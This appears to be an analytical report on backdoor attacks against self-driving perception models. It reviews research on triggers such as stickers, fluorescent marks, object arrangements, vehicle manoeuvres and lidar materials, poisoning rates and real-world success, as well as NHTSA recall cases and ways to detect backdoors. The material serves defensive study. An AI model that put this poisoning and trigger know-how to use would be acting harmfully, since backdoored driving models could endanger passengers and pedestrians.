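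Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a defender would have to test 66 subnetworks on average to find one with a detectable backdoor. A few difficult cases raise that average considerably. Across 12 versions of the attack, the number ranged from about 15 to 250, and half of the versions needed about 30 or fewer. Doing 66 times the normal amount of testing would be a burden for a carmaker, but not impossible. The bigger problem is that the researchers identified suspicious subnetworks by measuring their response to the known trigger. A real defender would not know the trigger and would have to run a less certain detection method on each subnetwork.

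A carmaker could avoid much of this search by letting the car use only a short list of subnetworks and testing them all. The backdoor could then affect the car only if the attacker's chosen subnetwork were on that list.

Georgia Tech's press release about the work, *Researchers Warn AI 'Blind Spot' Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes hackers taking control of a taxi and holding its passengers hostage. The experiments don't support that scenario, because they involved no vehicle, only image classifiers and pictures with a coloured square added digitally. The storm was only an illustration. The attacker also needs to know the SuperNet's structure and how the car selects subnetworks. The work does establish that a clean test result for one subnetwork is weak evidence about the others.

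### How much access attackers really have

In its experiments, VillainNet added a trigger to 10% of the training images. A common objection to backdoor research is that few real attackers could change that much. Grosse and colleagues compared their survey with an earlier review of 32 backdoor papers. In 20 of those papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other 12, less than 10%. But 71.6% of the survey's respondents said third parties had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said third parties had access.

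The figure fell from 6.6% to 4.7% when Grosse and colleagues also required that a third party could feed inputs to the finished model, as an attacker must to present the trigger. Almost every road vehicle meets this second condition, because anyone can put an object in front of its camera. So 6.6% is the more relevant figure, and it still supports the objection.

The objection is weaker for data that companies collect from public sources. Among respondents whose final dataset was closed to outsiders, 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources, where someone could have tampered with it before the company collected it. Grosse and colleagues note that nobody knows how well companies check such data. The objection is weakest for pretrained weights, since an attacker who publishes a model can poison as much of its training data as they like. A carmaker with limited time should therefore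 probably start with the models it gets from outside and the staff who can change its own models, and worry less about strangers adding a few pictures to a public dataset.

The survey is a rough guide to the car industry because only 9.2% of respondents' companies, or about 25, were carmakers or their suppliers, and the answers date from mid-2023. The answers also cover only access that practitioners knew about, so they would not include someone who had stolen a password. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be larger.

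### The public record

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in the perception model of a deployed vehicle. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A backdoor causes no incident until someone triggers it, and even then the failure may look like an ordinary missed sign. Manufacturers also don't routinely publish the weights and training records that an outside investigator would need to tell the difference.

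Cars have failed to stop for other reasons, documented mostly in records from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In the clearest case, the behavior was deliberate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, covers 53,822 cars with a "rolling stop" function. It let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if seven conditions held, including that the driver had enabled the function and the car detected no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. Tesla introduced the function through an over-the-air update in October 2020 and decided to disable it the same way after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function.

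This function was a little like a backdoor, since the car behaved differently when a particular set of conditions was present. But unlike with a backdoor stored in a network's weights, Tesla's engineers had written down the conditions, owners could see the setting, and the company could switch the function off.

A more ambiguous case involves red lights. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), into about 2.88 million Teslas with the company's driver-assistance software. That December it wrote to Tesla, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), that it would assess how accurately the software detected signals, signs and lane markings and whether the software responded appropriately. The Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* reproduces NHTSA's description of six crashes in which a Tesla entered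 a junction against a red light. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there.

A backdoor triggered by something at that junction could produce the same pattern, but so could an awkwardly placed traffic light or a map error, which are much more common. There is no sign of tampering in NHTSA's description. Some of the cars also came to a full stop before driving on, so a failure to notice the light at all doesn't obviously explain those incidents.

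Waymo's robotaxis have had a similar problem with school buses. In October 2025, after media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that cars had stopped or begun stopping for a school bus, then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The software had classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and needing to move out of the way.

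Waymo traced this to a release dated 20 August 2025, which had changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The feature that made cars move out of the way was older and had not caused the problem before. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It sent a fix to every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Being able to compare software versions helped Waymo find the cause, and the same kind of record would help investigators find out when a backdoor had entered a model.

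The fix didn't end the incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

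On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says its cars have received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA is still trying to identify what caused the incidents after the fix.

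## Which physical and sensor conditions can act as triggers?

An investigator who suspects a backdoor has to find a condition that was present whenever the car missed a sign and absent whenever it read one. It could be a sticker on the sign, but researchers have also trained models to respond to a glowing mark, the relative positions of two objects, and the movements of nearby cars. Triggers can be on or near the sign, in the light falling on it, in the camera, or elsewhere in the scene. Models that use lidar or thermal cameras can also respond to conditions that people can't see.

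A defender needs to know whether a trigger condition could occur by chance, whether a person would notice it, and whether the attacker could switch it on and off. If it could occur by chance, cars could miss signs with no attacker nearby, but the manufacturer would also be more likely to discover the backdoor in testing. A road crew can remove a visible mark, and a witness can report it. An attacker who can switch the trigger on and off can choose which car to affect and may leave less evidence.

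### On or near the sign

The simplest trigger is an object attached to the sign, like the stickers in the BadNets experiment. How often it works depends on the data and the network. In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues tested a BadNets-style patch on image classifiers with four different network designs, trained on traffic signs from Germany, Belgium and China. On average, the patch produced the attacker's label for 90.7% of the German signs, 87.8% of the Chinese signs and 71.3% of the Belgian signs. The researchers added the patch digitally rather than attaching it to real signs. The classifiers only labeled signs that had already been cropped out of the picture, so the test could not show whether a detector would miss a sign altogether.

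Ordinary objects have also worked as triggers, though mostly in attacks on tasks other than sign recognition. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) list earlier attacks that used traffic cones to disrupt lane detection, and footballs and balloons to disrupt vision-language driving models. Wu and colleagues add mud on the road as another trigger for lane detection. Backdoors in lane detection can make a car steer wrongly, but they don't make it miss a stop sign.

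Traffic signs collect stickers, graffiti, dirt and dents even without an attacker. Yuan and colleagues studied graffiti on real signs and based their trigger on the kind that people would be least likely to question. More ordinary marks are less suspicious, but they are also more likely to appear on other signs, which cars would then miss as well. A distinctive sticker rarely appears elsewhere by chance, but it is easier to spot.

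Wear, such as fading or rust, would be harder for an attacker to use as a trigger because it is widespread and nobody can add or remove it quickly. It could more plausibly create a backdoor by accident, for instance if annotators often overlooked damaged signs.

People can see all of these triggers, but few would think a sticker on a stop sign worth reporting. Cleaning a sign after a car has run it would destroy the evidence, so highway workers should photograph the sign first. An attached object affects every passing car that has the backdoor, and Yuan and colleagues point out that the attacker has to come back to remove it.

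### Light on the sign

An attacker can use light to control when a trigger appears. Two research groups did this with fluorescent ink, which is invisible in normal light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp.

On a closed road, Yuan and colleagues took 104 photographs of signs with the glowing mark from 5 metres away. They tested two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. The models had learned from German or Chinese sign images, and the researchers gave them backdoors with three different goals. The table shows the success rates, with a range where the German and Chinese versions differed.

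| Model | Sign disappears (%) | Blank sign becomes a stop sign (%) | Other sign becomes a stop sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 96.2–99.0 | 97.1–99.0 | 100 |
| YOLOv11 (detector) | 97.1–98.1 | 96.2–97.1 | 96.2–97.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (vision-language) | 95.2–100 | 95.2–96.2 | 100 |
| MiniGPT-4 (vision-language) | 94.2–97.1 | 94.2–98.1 | 96.2–99.0 |

Only the disappearance results concern missed signs, since the other two attacks created false stop signs. Yuan and colleagues give no separate figure for real stop signs, and the disappearance examples they print show speed limit signs. Each of the 104 photographs counts for almost a percentage point, so the differences between models amount to a few photographs. On clean images, the backdoors lowered the detectors' mean average precision by an average of only 0.14 points.

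The paper does not report how a model without the backdoor handled the same photographs. The glowing mark covers part of the sign, so it might cause some errors in such a model too, as the yellow square did in BadNets. Such errors are unlikely to explain success rates above 94%, but the backdoor's contribution could be somewhat smaller than the rates in the table.

Wu and colleagues used classifiers, so their models misread signs rather than missing them. With digital triggers, the attack's average success rate was between 97.0% and 97.6% on the three national sign collections. Outdoors, the attack worked from as far as 4 metres at night, but in daylight the mark was not clearly visible beyond 2 metres. They also filmed a sign for a minute while turning the lamp on and off. The model misread the sign both times the lamp came on and read it correctly in between, which is direct evidence that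 an attacker could turn a trigger on for one car and off before the next.

The ink stays on the sign after the attack, and an investigator could look for it with an ultraviolet lamp. Wu and colleagues say the attack leaves no lasting trace, but this is true only of what a passer-by would see. During the attack, someone has to bring a lamp near the sign, and people can see the glow while it lasts.

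The ink and lamp are very unlikely to come together by accident, but ordinary paint that looks like the glowing mark might activate the same backdoor, because the model receives only the colours in the image. Neither paper reports testing this. If paint does work, a tester could search for the backdoor with ordinary coloured marks, and the attacker would have less control over the trigger than the experiments suggest.

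An attacker can use a laser as a trigger by projecting a spot onto a sign from a distance. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier backdoor of this kind and note that people can see the light and trace it to its source. A laser spot is unlikely to occur by chance, and the attacker can turn it on and off. But lasers can also fool models that have no backdoor. Wu and colleagues compare their attack with two of this type, one using a visible beam and the other infrared light, and neither requires access to the training data. A coloured spot in a car's recordings would therefore not be enough to show that the model had a backdoor.

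Reflections, such as those a windscreen can leave in a camera image, are a less practical light trigger. Yuan and colleagues list an earlier attack on sign recognition that used reflections only in edited images, and they consider it infeasible on real roads. Reflections occur constantly in normal driving, so people would soon notice a backdoor that responded to many of them. An attacker also has little control over what a moving car's windscreen reflects. People at the roadside would see nothing unusual, although someone reviewing the camera's images might.

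### In the camera

A coloured or patterned filter over the lens would change every image the camera takes. If a backdoor responded to the filter, the car could miss every stop sign on its route without the attacker touching any of the signs. The attacker would need physical access to the car, though, and couldn't easily remove the filter while the car was moving.

Dirt, a scratch or a tinted windscreen might by chance produce an image similar to one taken through a filter. Passengers would probably not notice a small filter on a camera, but the car's software could check for one, because the same tint or pattern would appear in every frame and the images would no longer match those from the car's other cameras.

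A filter could also make a model without a backdoor fail by degrading the image, as electromagnetic interference did in simulations by Liao and colleagues. A tester would therefore need to compare the suspect model's results with those of a backdoor-free model under the same filter.

### Where objects stand

In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is the relative position of two ordinary objects. The experiments used a person holding an umbrella overhead. In one version, the detector missed the person, and in another it misclassified them as a stop sign. The attacker changes only labels, as a dishonest labelling contractor could.

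The researchers filmed nine videos and ran them through two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv8. In six of the videos, the person and umbrella stayed in a triggering position while the lighting, distance or viewing angle varied. YOLOv3 missed the person in an average of 99.7% of frames, and YOLOv8 in 98.8%. In the other three videos, the umbrella moved, and the detectors missed the person in about 95% to 96% of the frames where the position matched the trigger.

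The backdoor also activated in some frames where the position did not match. For disappearance, this happened in an average of 0.5% of non-matching frames with YOLOv3 and 1.6% with YOLOv8. In the worst video, YOLOv8 reported the person as a stop sign in 11% of non-matching frames. The failures and false activations in that video occurred when the umbrella was very close to the edge of the range that counted as a trigger.

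*CIS-BA* offers some evidence that the detector learned the relationship between the objects. YOLOv3 processes an image at several levels of detail, and the researchers found signs of the backdoor at a coarser level, where one cell of the network covers enough of the image to include both the person and the umbrella. They found none at the finest level, where a cell probably covers too little to relate the two.

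All of these tests involved people, not road signs. A stop sign paired with another common object might work the same way. However, the attacker can't add images, so the arrangement must already be fairly common in the training data, which would help a defender. The person and umbrella appeared in the right position in 1,779 of 118,287 training images, or 1.5%, and the attack's success became stable only when that share exceeded about 0.9%.

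An arrangement that common should also appear in a manufacturer's test data, with about 75 examples in a set of 5,000 images if the rate is the same. The detectors' overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so a tester would not find the problem from the score alone. But a tester who looked through the people the detectors missed would have a good chance of noticing that many were under umbrellas.

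The arrangement of objects would give a passer-by no reason to be suspicious. The attacker could switch the trigger on and off by moving one of the objects, which is easy if a person can carry it. Other people could also create the same arrangement by accident.

### How other vehicles move

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used vehicle movements as triggers in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. They attacked driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded drives where each action has a reward. The agents drove in a simulator and received data such as their own speed and the distance to surrounding vehicles, not camera images. Because the agents had no signs to read, the researchers trained the backdoor to make them turn left or brake suddenly.

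One trigger was two other vehicles passing the car at the same time. When this happened, the main backdoored agent failed all 100 test trips at each of three difficulty levels. Without the trigger, it failed 0%, 15% and 33% of trips on the easy, medium and hard maps, compared with 0%, 23% and 18% for an agent without a backdoor. A more complicated manoeuvre, in which one vehicle braked while another overtook, was a less reliable trigger, causing failures on 56% to 90% of trips.

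A simple version of this backdoor would be easy to discover, because agents trained only on the trigger also failed on 78% to 100% of trips with similar manoeuvres, such as one car passing instead of two. Additional training on these manoeuvres cut the failure rate to 13% or less. The researchers also tried to make the backdoor respond only to cars passing at a particular speed, but it activated at speeds from 25 to 80 miles per hour.

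To see how often the triggers occur by chance, Chen and colleagues searched recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006. They estimated frequencies between 0.065% and 0.130% for their three manoeuvres and concluded that the triggers are uncommon in daily driving. The highest figure, for two cars passing together, means that about one in every 770 passing events would activate the backdoor. (The estimates for the other two manoeuvres are rougher because the researchers had no good total to divide by.)

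One in 770 passing events is rare for a single car, but a manufacturer's fleet with 10,000 such events a day would encounter the trigger about 13 times a day. Engineers would then see cars turning or braking for no apparent reason, possibly before the model reached any customers.

Other drivers would probably take the manoeuvre for ordinary traffic. The attackers could start and stop it at will, but they would need two drivers who could coordinate their positions around the target. The target's sensors would also record both vehicles, so an investigator could check whether the same manoeuvre preceded several incidents.

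### Weather

In these experiments, weather was a possible source of interference with the trigger, not the trigger itself. Yuan and colleagues found that their fluorescent mark still made models misread signs in 87.5% to 93.3% of photographs in rain and fog. Chen and colleagues simulated fog by deleting some of the distance measurements and rain by making the road more slippery. With the two passing vehicles as the trigger, the main agent still failed on 89% of trips in fog and all trips in rain.

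Fog or heavy rain could in principle be the trigger. Nobody would find the weather suspicious, and the attacker would not need to visit the road. But the attacker would have to wait for the right weather, which would affect every car with the backdoor in the area. Testers could find such a backdoor by comparing how often the car misses stop signs in different weather, unless the trigger was weather they rarely test in, such as a dust storm.

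### What lidar and thermal cameras detect

Lidar and thermal cameras do little to help a car read a sign. Lidar measures where the sign is and how strongly it reflects a laser pulse. *Mirage* notes that traffic signs reflect so strongly that they reach the top of the sensor's brightness scale, but the car can't use that brightness to read what is written on them. A thermal camera measures heat, and the letters on a sign are usually about as warm as the background. At a junction, backdoors that use these sensors matter mainly because they could hide the people and vehicles the car has to stop for.

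In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) used the surface material of an object attached to a car as the trigger. They collected about 500 pairs of camera images and lidar scans outdoors with the physical trigger present. In most of their tests, the backdoor was meant to shrink the box that the detector draws around the car, and they measured success by how much it shrank. By that measure, the attack scored between 90.2% and 94.0% on three lidar detectors. Two earlier attacks, which did not model how real materials reflect laser light, scored between 34% and 50% on the same data. In a test on one of the detectors, a backdoor designed to make boxes disappear removed 95.3% of them.

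Triggers that looked similar to people had very different effects on the lidar model, with success rates ranging from 37% to 96% across six surface materials. A driver behind the car would see an ordinary object and couldn't tell whether it would activate the backdoor. The three versions made of paper had a success rate of about 50%, which suggests that innocent objects of the same kind could sometimes activate it too. The attacker can't switch the material off, but can remove the object or drive the car away.

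Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested a model that combines lidar with a camera, and the attack success rate was 95.9%, even though they had altered only the lidar data in training. A second sensor is therefore not an independent check if the same backdoored model processes the data from both.

In *Mirage*, the trigger is an object's shape rather than its material, and all of the tests used edited lidar data. The researchers altered only 16 of the 3,260 training scans. When they inserted a dense cluster of points around pedestrians and cyclists, PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, reported 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists as cars, an average of 73%.

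For comparison, the researchers repeated the whole process with a cluster of randomly placed points. With this cluster, PointPillars labeled 42% of the people as cars. With either cluster, it missed nearly everyone it didn't label as a car, so it failed to recognize 99% of people with the designed cluster and 100% with the random one. On a second detector, SECOND, the random cluster produced more false cars than the designed one (56.5% against 47.5%) when the researchers counted low-confidence detections. When they required a confidence of at least 0.5, the designed cluster produced more (25.5% against 8.0%).

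*Mirage* does not report how often a detector without the backdoor misses people when the same cluster is in view. The detector may have missed some people because the extra points made them hard to recognise, which would happen with or without a backdoor. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the backdoor makes people disappear than that careful design produces more convincing false cars.

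The main version of the cluster was initially wider than a pedestrian, and the researchers have not built a physical one. They expect a smaller device would look like a decoration or street furniture, and they describe its concealment as moderate. Random clusters also worked, so a bulky, reflective load on a bicycle might set off the backdoor by chance. The attacker could control the trigger only by adding or removing the object.

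With a thermal camera, an unusual temperature could act as a trigger, much as an unusual material could for some other sensors. People can't see heat, so a warm object could look ordinary, and an attacker could switch the trigger on and off by heating the object and letting it cool. But roads are full of warm engines, exhausts and sunlit surfaces, so a backdoor that responded to any hot spot would activate constantly. The trigger would need to be a more specific pattern of heat.

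### Models that explain what they see

A vision-language model can describe a scene and recommend an action, and a backdoor can change both. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the fluorescent mark made the models miss a sign. In one printed answer, a model described a safe road with no traffic sign and recommended that the car carry on as before. The explanation matched the wrong action, so a safety check that only compared the two for contradictions would have missed the error.

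The model's written answers might still help an investigator. In two of the printed examples of false stop signs, the model mentioned the mark drawn on the sign but still called the sign a stop sign. If a developer stores a model's descriptions of each scene, engineers could search them for unusual objects that keep appearing alongside errors. A detector that outputs only boxes for a fixed list of classes produces no descriptions to search.

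Keeping the target model secret provides only limited protection. Yuan and colleagues used other vision-language models to write the initial answers for the poisoned examples, then included those examples in MiniGPT-4's training data. The attack succeeded more than 79% of the time when over 4% of the training examples were poisoned. The success rate was higher with answers based on LLaVA-1.5 than with answers based on GPT-4o, whose more complex style seems to have been harder for MiniGPT-4 to learn.

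These results are only indirect evidence about the models in cars. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are general-purpose models from 2023, and the researchers showed them photographs of signs rather than having them control a vehicle. Their driving advice could be poor even without a trigger. In one answer, a 30 speed limit required a complete stop, and in another, a blank sign meant "turn left".

Other researchers have used footballs and balloons as triggers against vision-language driving models. These objects are common and visible, and an attacker can't remove them remotely. According to Chen and colleagues, these attacks link an object in the image to a dangerous instruction for the rest of the driving system. The model could therefore detect the stop sign and still recommend driving on, so testers need to check the recommended action as well as detection.

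### Comparing the triggers

An attacker has the most precise control over triggers such as a lamp or a coordinated manoeuvre, but these require someone or something near the target car at the right moment. Triggers such as weather or a common arrangement of objects don't require anyone nearby, but they also occur by accident, which gives the manufacturer more chances to find the backdoor.

| Condition | Evidence | Could it occur by chance? | Would a person notice? | Can the attacker switch it on and off? |
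|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker or graffiti | Signs, in photographs and edited images | Yes if common, rarely if distinctive | Yes, but might ignore it | Only by attaching or removing it |
| Wear or dirt | Reasoning only | Yes, often | Yes, but would think it normal | No |
| Fluorescent mark | Signs, in photographs on closed roads | Very unlikely, unless similar paint also works | Only while it glows | Yes |
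| Laser spot | Signs, in physical tests | Unlikely | Yes, while the laser is on | Yes |
| Reflection | Signs, in edited images | Yes, constantly | Only in the car's images | Hardly |
| Filter over the lens | Reasoning only | Possibly, through dirt or tinted glass | Probably not | Only with access to the car |
| Position of two objects | People, in filmed videos | Yes | No | Yes, by moving an object |
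| Movement of other vehicles | Simulated driving without signs | Yes, regularly across a large fleet | Probably not | Yes, with coordinated drivers |
| Weather | Reasoning only | Yes | Yes, but would think it normal | No |
| Surface material seen by lidar | Cars, in outdoor lidar scans | Possibly, with similar objects | They would see the object but not what makes it a trigger | Only by removing the object |
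| Object shape seen by lidar | Pedestrians and cyclists, in edited scans | Possibly, with bulky loads | Probably | Only by removing the object |
| Temperature seen by a thermal camera | Reasoning only | Yes, unless the pattern is specific | No | Yes, but slowly |

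## How reliably do triggers work outside the laboratory?

Most of the success rates above come from edited images or photographs taken a few metres away. A car approaching a junction films the trigger at speed, from changing distances and angles, and in varying light. Backdoors can still work on real signs under these conditions, but usually less often than in edited images. With some attacks that had looked effective, the detector still detected the sign correctly almost every time.

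### Why a trigger can fail on the road

Distance is a problem for small triggers because it shrinks them in the image. An object of width W at distance d appears about this many pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels:

f × W / d

If the camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, a US stop sign 76 centimetres wide appears about 150 pixels wide at 10 metres, and a 7.6-centimetre sticky note on it appears 15 pixels wide. The note's width falls to 8 pixels at 20 metres and 3 at 50. Software may remove more detail by shrinking each image before the detector processes it. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs around 20 metres to brake, so a trigger that starts working at 10 metres may be too late, because the car has probably already detected the sign.

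A backdoor can be sensitive to this change in size. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer detector to label every object as a person when an image contained a trigger 50 pixels wide. The attack success rate was 87% at that width, about 70% at twice the width, and under 10% at 10 pixels.

*BadDet+* found a similar weakness in the clean-label disappearance attack by Cheng and colleagues. On Faster R-CNN, the attack hid 61.8% of objects when the trigger had the same fixed size in training and testing, but 38.2% when the researchers scaled it to each object. With triggers of varied sizes in training, the attack hid about 62% of objects in both tests. So a carmaker can't assume that distance will protect its cars just because one backdoor failed at long range.

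The trigger's position matters in much the same way. When Liu and colleagues trained a detector with the trigger always in one corner of the image, it missed 96.7% of objects when the trigger was there. When they moved the trigger across a grid covering the whole image, it missed an average of 16.2%. Their own attack, which varied the trigger's position, size and viewing angle during training, averaged 90.6%. These success rates come from images with a picture of a mug pasted in as the trigger, although the paper's title calls the attack practical.

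Viewing angle is less of a problem for a sticker on a sign than for an object elsewhere in the scene. If a sign stands 3 metres to one side of the camera's path and faces along the road, a camera 10 metres away sees it about 17 degrees from head-on, which makes it look only 4% narrower. A trigger on a parked van or a pedestrian could face in any direction.

Motion blur gets worse as the car approaches. At 30 miles per hour with a 10-millisecond exposure, the same sign blurs by about 2 pixels at 20 metres and 8 pixels at 10 metres, which is half the width of the sticky note. Daylight exposures are usually much shorter, so blur matters mostly at dusk and at night.

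A trigger edited into an image is identical every time, but a real sticker's colours change with sunlight, shade, the printer and the material. The sticker may also fade, curl or go on crooked.

Image compression also removes fine detail, but it seems to offer little protection. *BadDet+* tested JPEG compression on images and found no setting that greatly reduced the backdoor's success without also making the detector much worse at normal detection. At a quality setting of 25, which is heavy compression, the paper's misclassification attack still succeeded on more than 60% of triggered objects.

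### Filming real triggers

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticised earlier attacks on detectors for working only in the digital world. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues reported the first large test on road signs in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024). They filmed physical triggers on traffic signs from a moving car and on vehicles from a drone, producing a test set of 44 videos with more than 32,000 frames. For the signs, they drove past at 30 to 80 kilometres per hour, filming from 10 to 60 metres away with a phone on the dashboard. The triggers were a Post-it note and a flower sticker. They put the note at the top or bottom of the sign or just outside it, filmed in direct sun and in shade, and included videos with no trigger.

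Doan and colleagues found that the usual method of poisoning training data with edited images did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors, although it had worked on classifiers. A likely reason is that a classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, so the trigger always fills about the same share of the input. A detector has to recognize the sign at every size, and the backdoor has to work on all the boxes the detector proposes for the sign.

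They then developed a poisoning method called MORPHING, which they describe as remarkably successful with physical triggers. In their demonstration videos, the detector misses some stop signs and reports others as 110 km/h speed limits. The videos are direct evidence that a physical trigger can make a detector miss a real stop sign filmed from a moving car, but they are selected examples, so they can't show how often the attack fails.

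Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, measured the effect of distance and angle more systematically, though not on stop signs. They designed their backdoors to disable a detector completely, by making it either report large numbers of false boxes or miss every object in view. They filmed 100 consecutive frames in each of five regions between 1 and 5 metres from the trigger. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack worked on YOLOv5.

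| Trigger | Region 1, nearest (%) | Region 2 (%) | Region 3 (%) | Region 4 (%) | Region 5, farthest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chessboard pattern | 54.1 | 82.8 | 31.7 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Real basketball | 53.7 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 40.5 |

The chessboard was also much more sensitive to angle than the basketball. It worked in 93.1% of frames in the middle region but only 15% to 17% at the two sides, while the basketball worked in 91.5% and about 59%. Zhang and colleagues had trained the basketball backdoor on many slightly different pictures of basketballs. When they used one fixed picture as the trigger instead, the average success rate across the five distances was 37.6%, about the same as for the chessboard and half the 75.0% for the real ball. The basketball probably did better because its training pictures varied and because a ball looks similar from every side.

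Even the real basketball failed to trigger the backdoor in most frames at the far end of a 5-metre range, and a car has to detect a stop sign from several times that distance. A larger object might work from farther away, but the experiment didn't test this.

*CIS-BA* reports the longest range in a controlled test, using a person's position under an umbrella as the trigger. YOLOv8 missed the person in 96.4% of frames in a video where they were between 1 and 17 metres from the camera, and in 96.5% when they turned through a full circle at 5.5 metres. The relative position of two objects stays much the same as they move away from the camera, whereas a sticker loses detail. A person with an umbrella is also far bigger than a sticker, which may explain part of the difference.

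Other researchers have filmed clothing as a trigger. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) used about 11,800 images and video frames in which T-shirts and hats were meant to make a detector miss people nearby. Like the umbrella videos, these images show how triggers affect the detection of people, who appear much larger than a road sign at the same distance.

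### One sign with two labels

The main recent evidence on signs comes from *BadDet+* (January 2026). The researchers trained four detectors on a large public collection of street images, using a blue square as the trigger. They tested the detectors on new edited images and on Doan and colleagues' photographs of real signs with a physical trigger at the top, the bottom or both.

A detector can report one sign under two labels, so the study measured both the attack success rate (how often the wrong label appears) and the true detection rate (how often the right label still appears). Earlier studies of misclassification had relied mainly on the attack success rate.

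A reported box counts towards either rate only if it matches the sign's position, meaning that the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Each test image has a trigger on only one sign, so other triggers can't affect the result.

The table compares the new attack with the misclassification attack from *BadDet* (Chan et al., 2022). The figures are averages over the three trigger positions. FCOS is a one-stage detector like YOLOv5, and DINO is a transformer.

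| Detector | Attack | Wrong label, edited images (%) | Right label, edited images (%) | Wrong label, photographs (%) | Right label, photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Older | 93.3 | 34.5 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| FCOS | New | 96.4 | 6.8 | 85.2 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Older | 95.7 | 85.7 | 94.1 | 99.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | New | 97.8 | 4.1 | 89.8 | 26.8 |
| DINO | Older | 94.1 | 5.8 | 79.8 | 22.2 |
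| DINO | New | 95.7 | 2.0 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| YOLOv5 | Older | 96.6 | 3.1 | 82.1 | 21.8 |
| YOLOv5 | New | 92.0 | 7.5 | 67.7 | 30.9 |

The true detection rate, which is the share of signs the detector still reports correctly, is a more useful measure of missed stop signs than the attack's success rate. On Faster R-CNN, the older attack had a 94% success rate on photographs, but the detector still reported 99% of the signs correctly. At least 93% of the signs therefore had both the correct label and the wrong one, and only 1% lost the correct label. The new attack had a slightly lower success rate, but it made 73% of the signs lose their correct label.

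The attack success rate can also understate the gap between edited and real triggers. For the older attack on Faster R-CNN, the rate barely changed between edited images and photographs. But in all eight rows of the table, detectors still gave the correct label more often on photographs than on edited images, by 13 to 47 percentage points.

The older attack did work on DINO and YOLOv5, and it beat the new one on YOLOv5. The researchers attribute this to how the detectors match objects to predictions during training. DINO and YOLOv5 match each object to a single prediction, so a false label concentrates its effect on that prediction. Faster R-CNN and FCOS can match several overlapping predictions to one object, which spreads the effect and makes it more likely that a correct box will remain.

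### Signs that disappear

*BadDet+* counts a disappearance attack as successful when the detector reports no box with the sign's correct class. The next table compares the new attack with the one from *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, the 2022 study that trained detectors to miss any object carrying the trigger.

| Detector | 2022 attack, edited images (%) | 2022 attack, photographs (%) | New attack, edited images (%) | New attack, photographs (%) |
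|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 61.9 | 15.4 | 93.8 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.0 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 62.0 |
| DINO | 28.0 | 27.1 | 97.8 | 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.3 | 38.1 | 93.0 | 65.6 |

The new attack's success rate fell by 13 to 34 percentage points when the researchers switched from edited images to photographs of physical triggers. Faster R-CNN still missed about 60% of the signs in the photographs, and DINO missed 85%. The 2022 attack hid almost no signs from Faster R-CNN, even in edited images.

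Some of these signs might have gone undetected anyway. *BadDet+* doesn't report how often detectors without a backdoor miss the signs in the same photographs, but the failed attacks allow a rough estimate. After the 2022 attack, Faster R-CNN still detected 99.5% of the signs with the physical trigger on them, so ordinary errors probably explain very little of the 62%. On FCOS, the 2022 attack, a variant of it and MORPHING each hid about 15% of signs, which suggests that FCOS might miss roughly 15% even without a backdoor. Those misses would account for a quarter of the new attack's apparent success on that detector.

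MORPHING did much worse in these tests than Doan and colleagues' description suggests. On photographs, it hid 7.7% of signs from Faster R-CNN and 54.9% from DINO. However, *BadDet+* adapted it to hide signs of every class, and the method works by adding objects to fairly empty scenes, so its results may depend on the training images. The retest shows the method is less dependable than it first appeared, but doesn't contradict the demonstrations on particular signs.

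### What mean average precision measures

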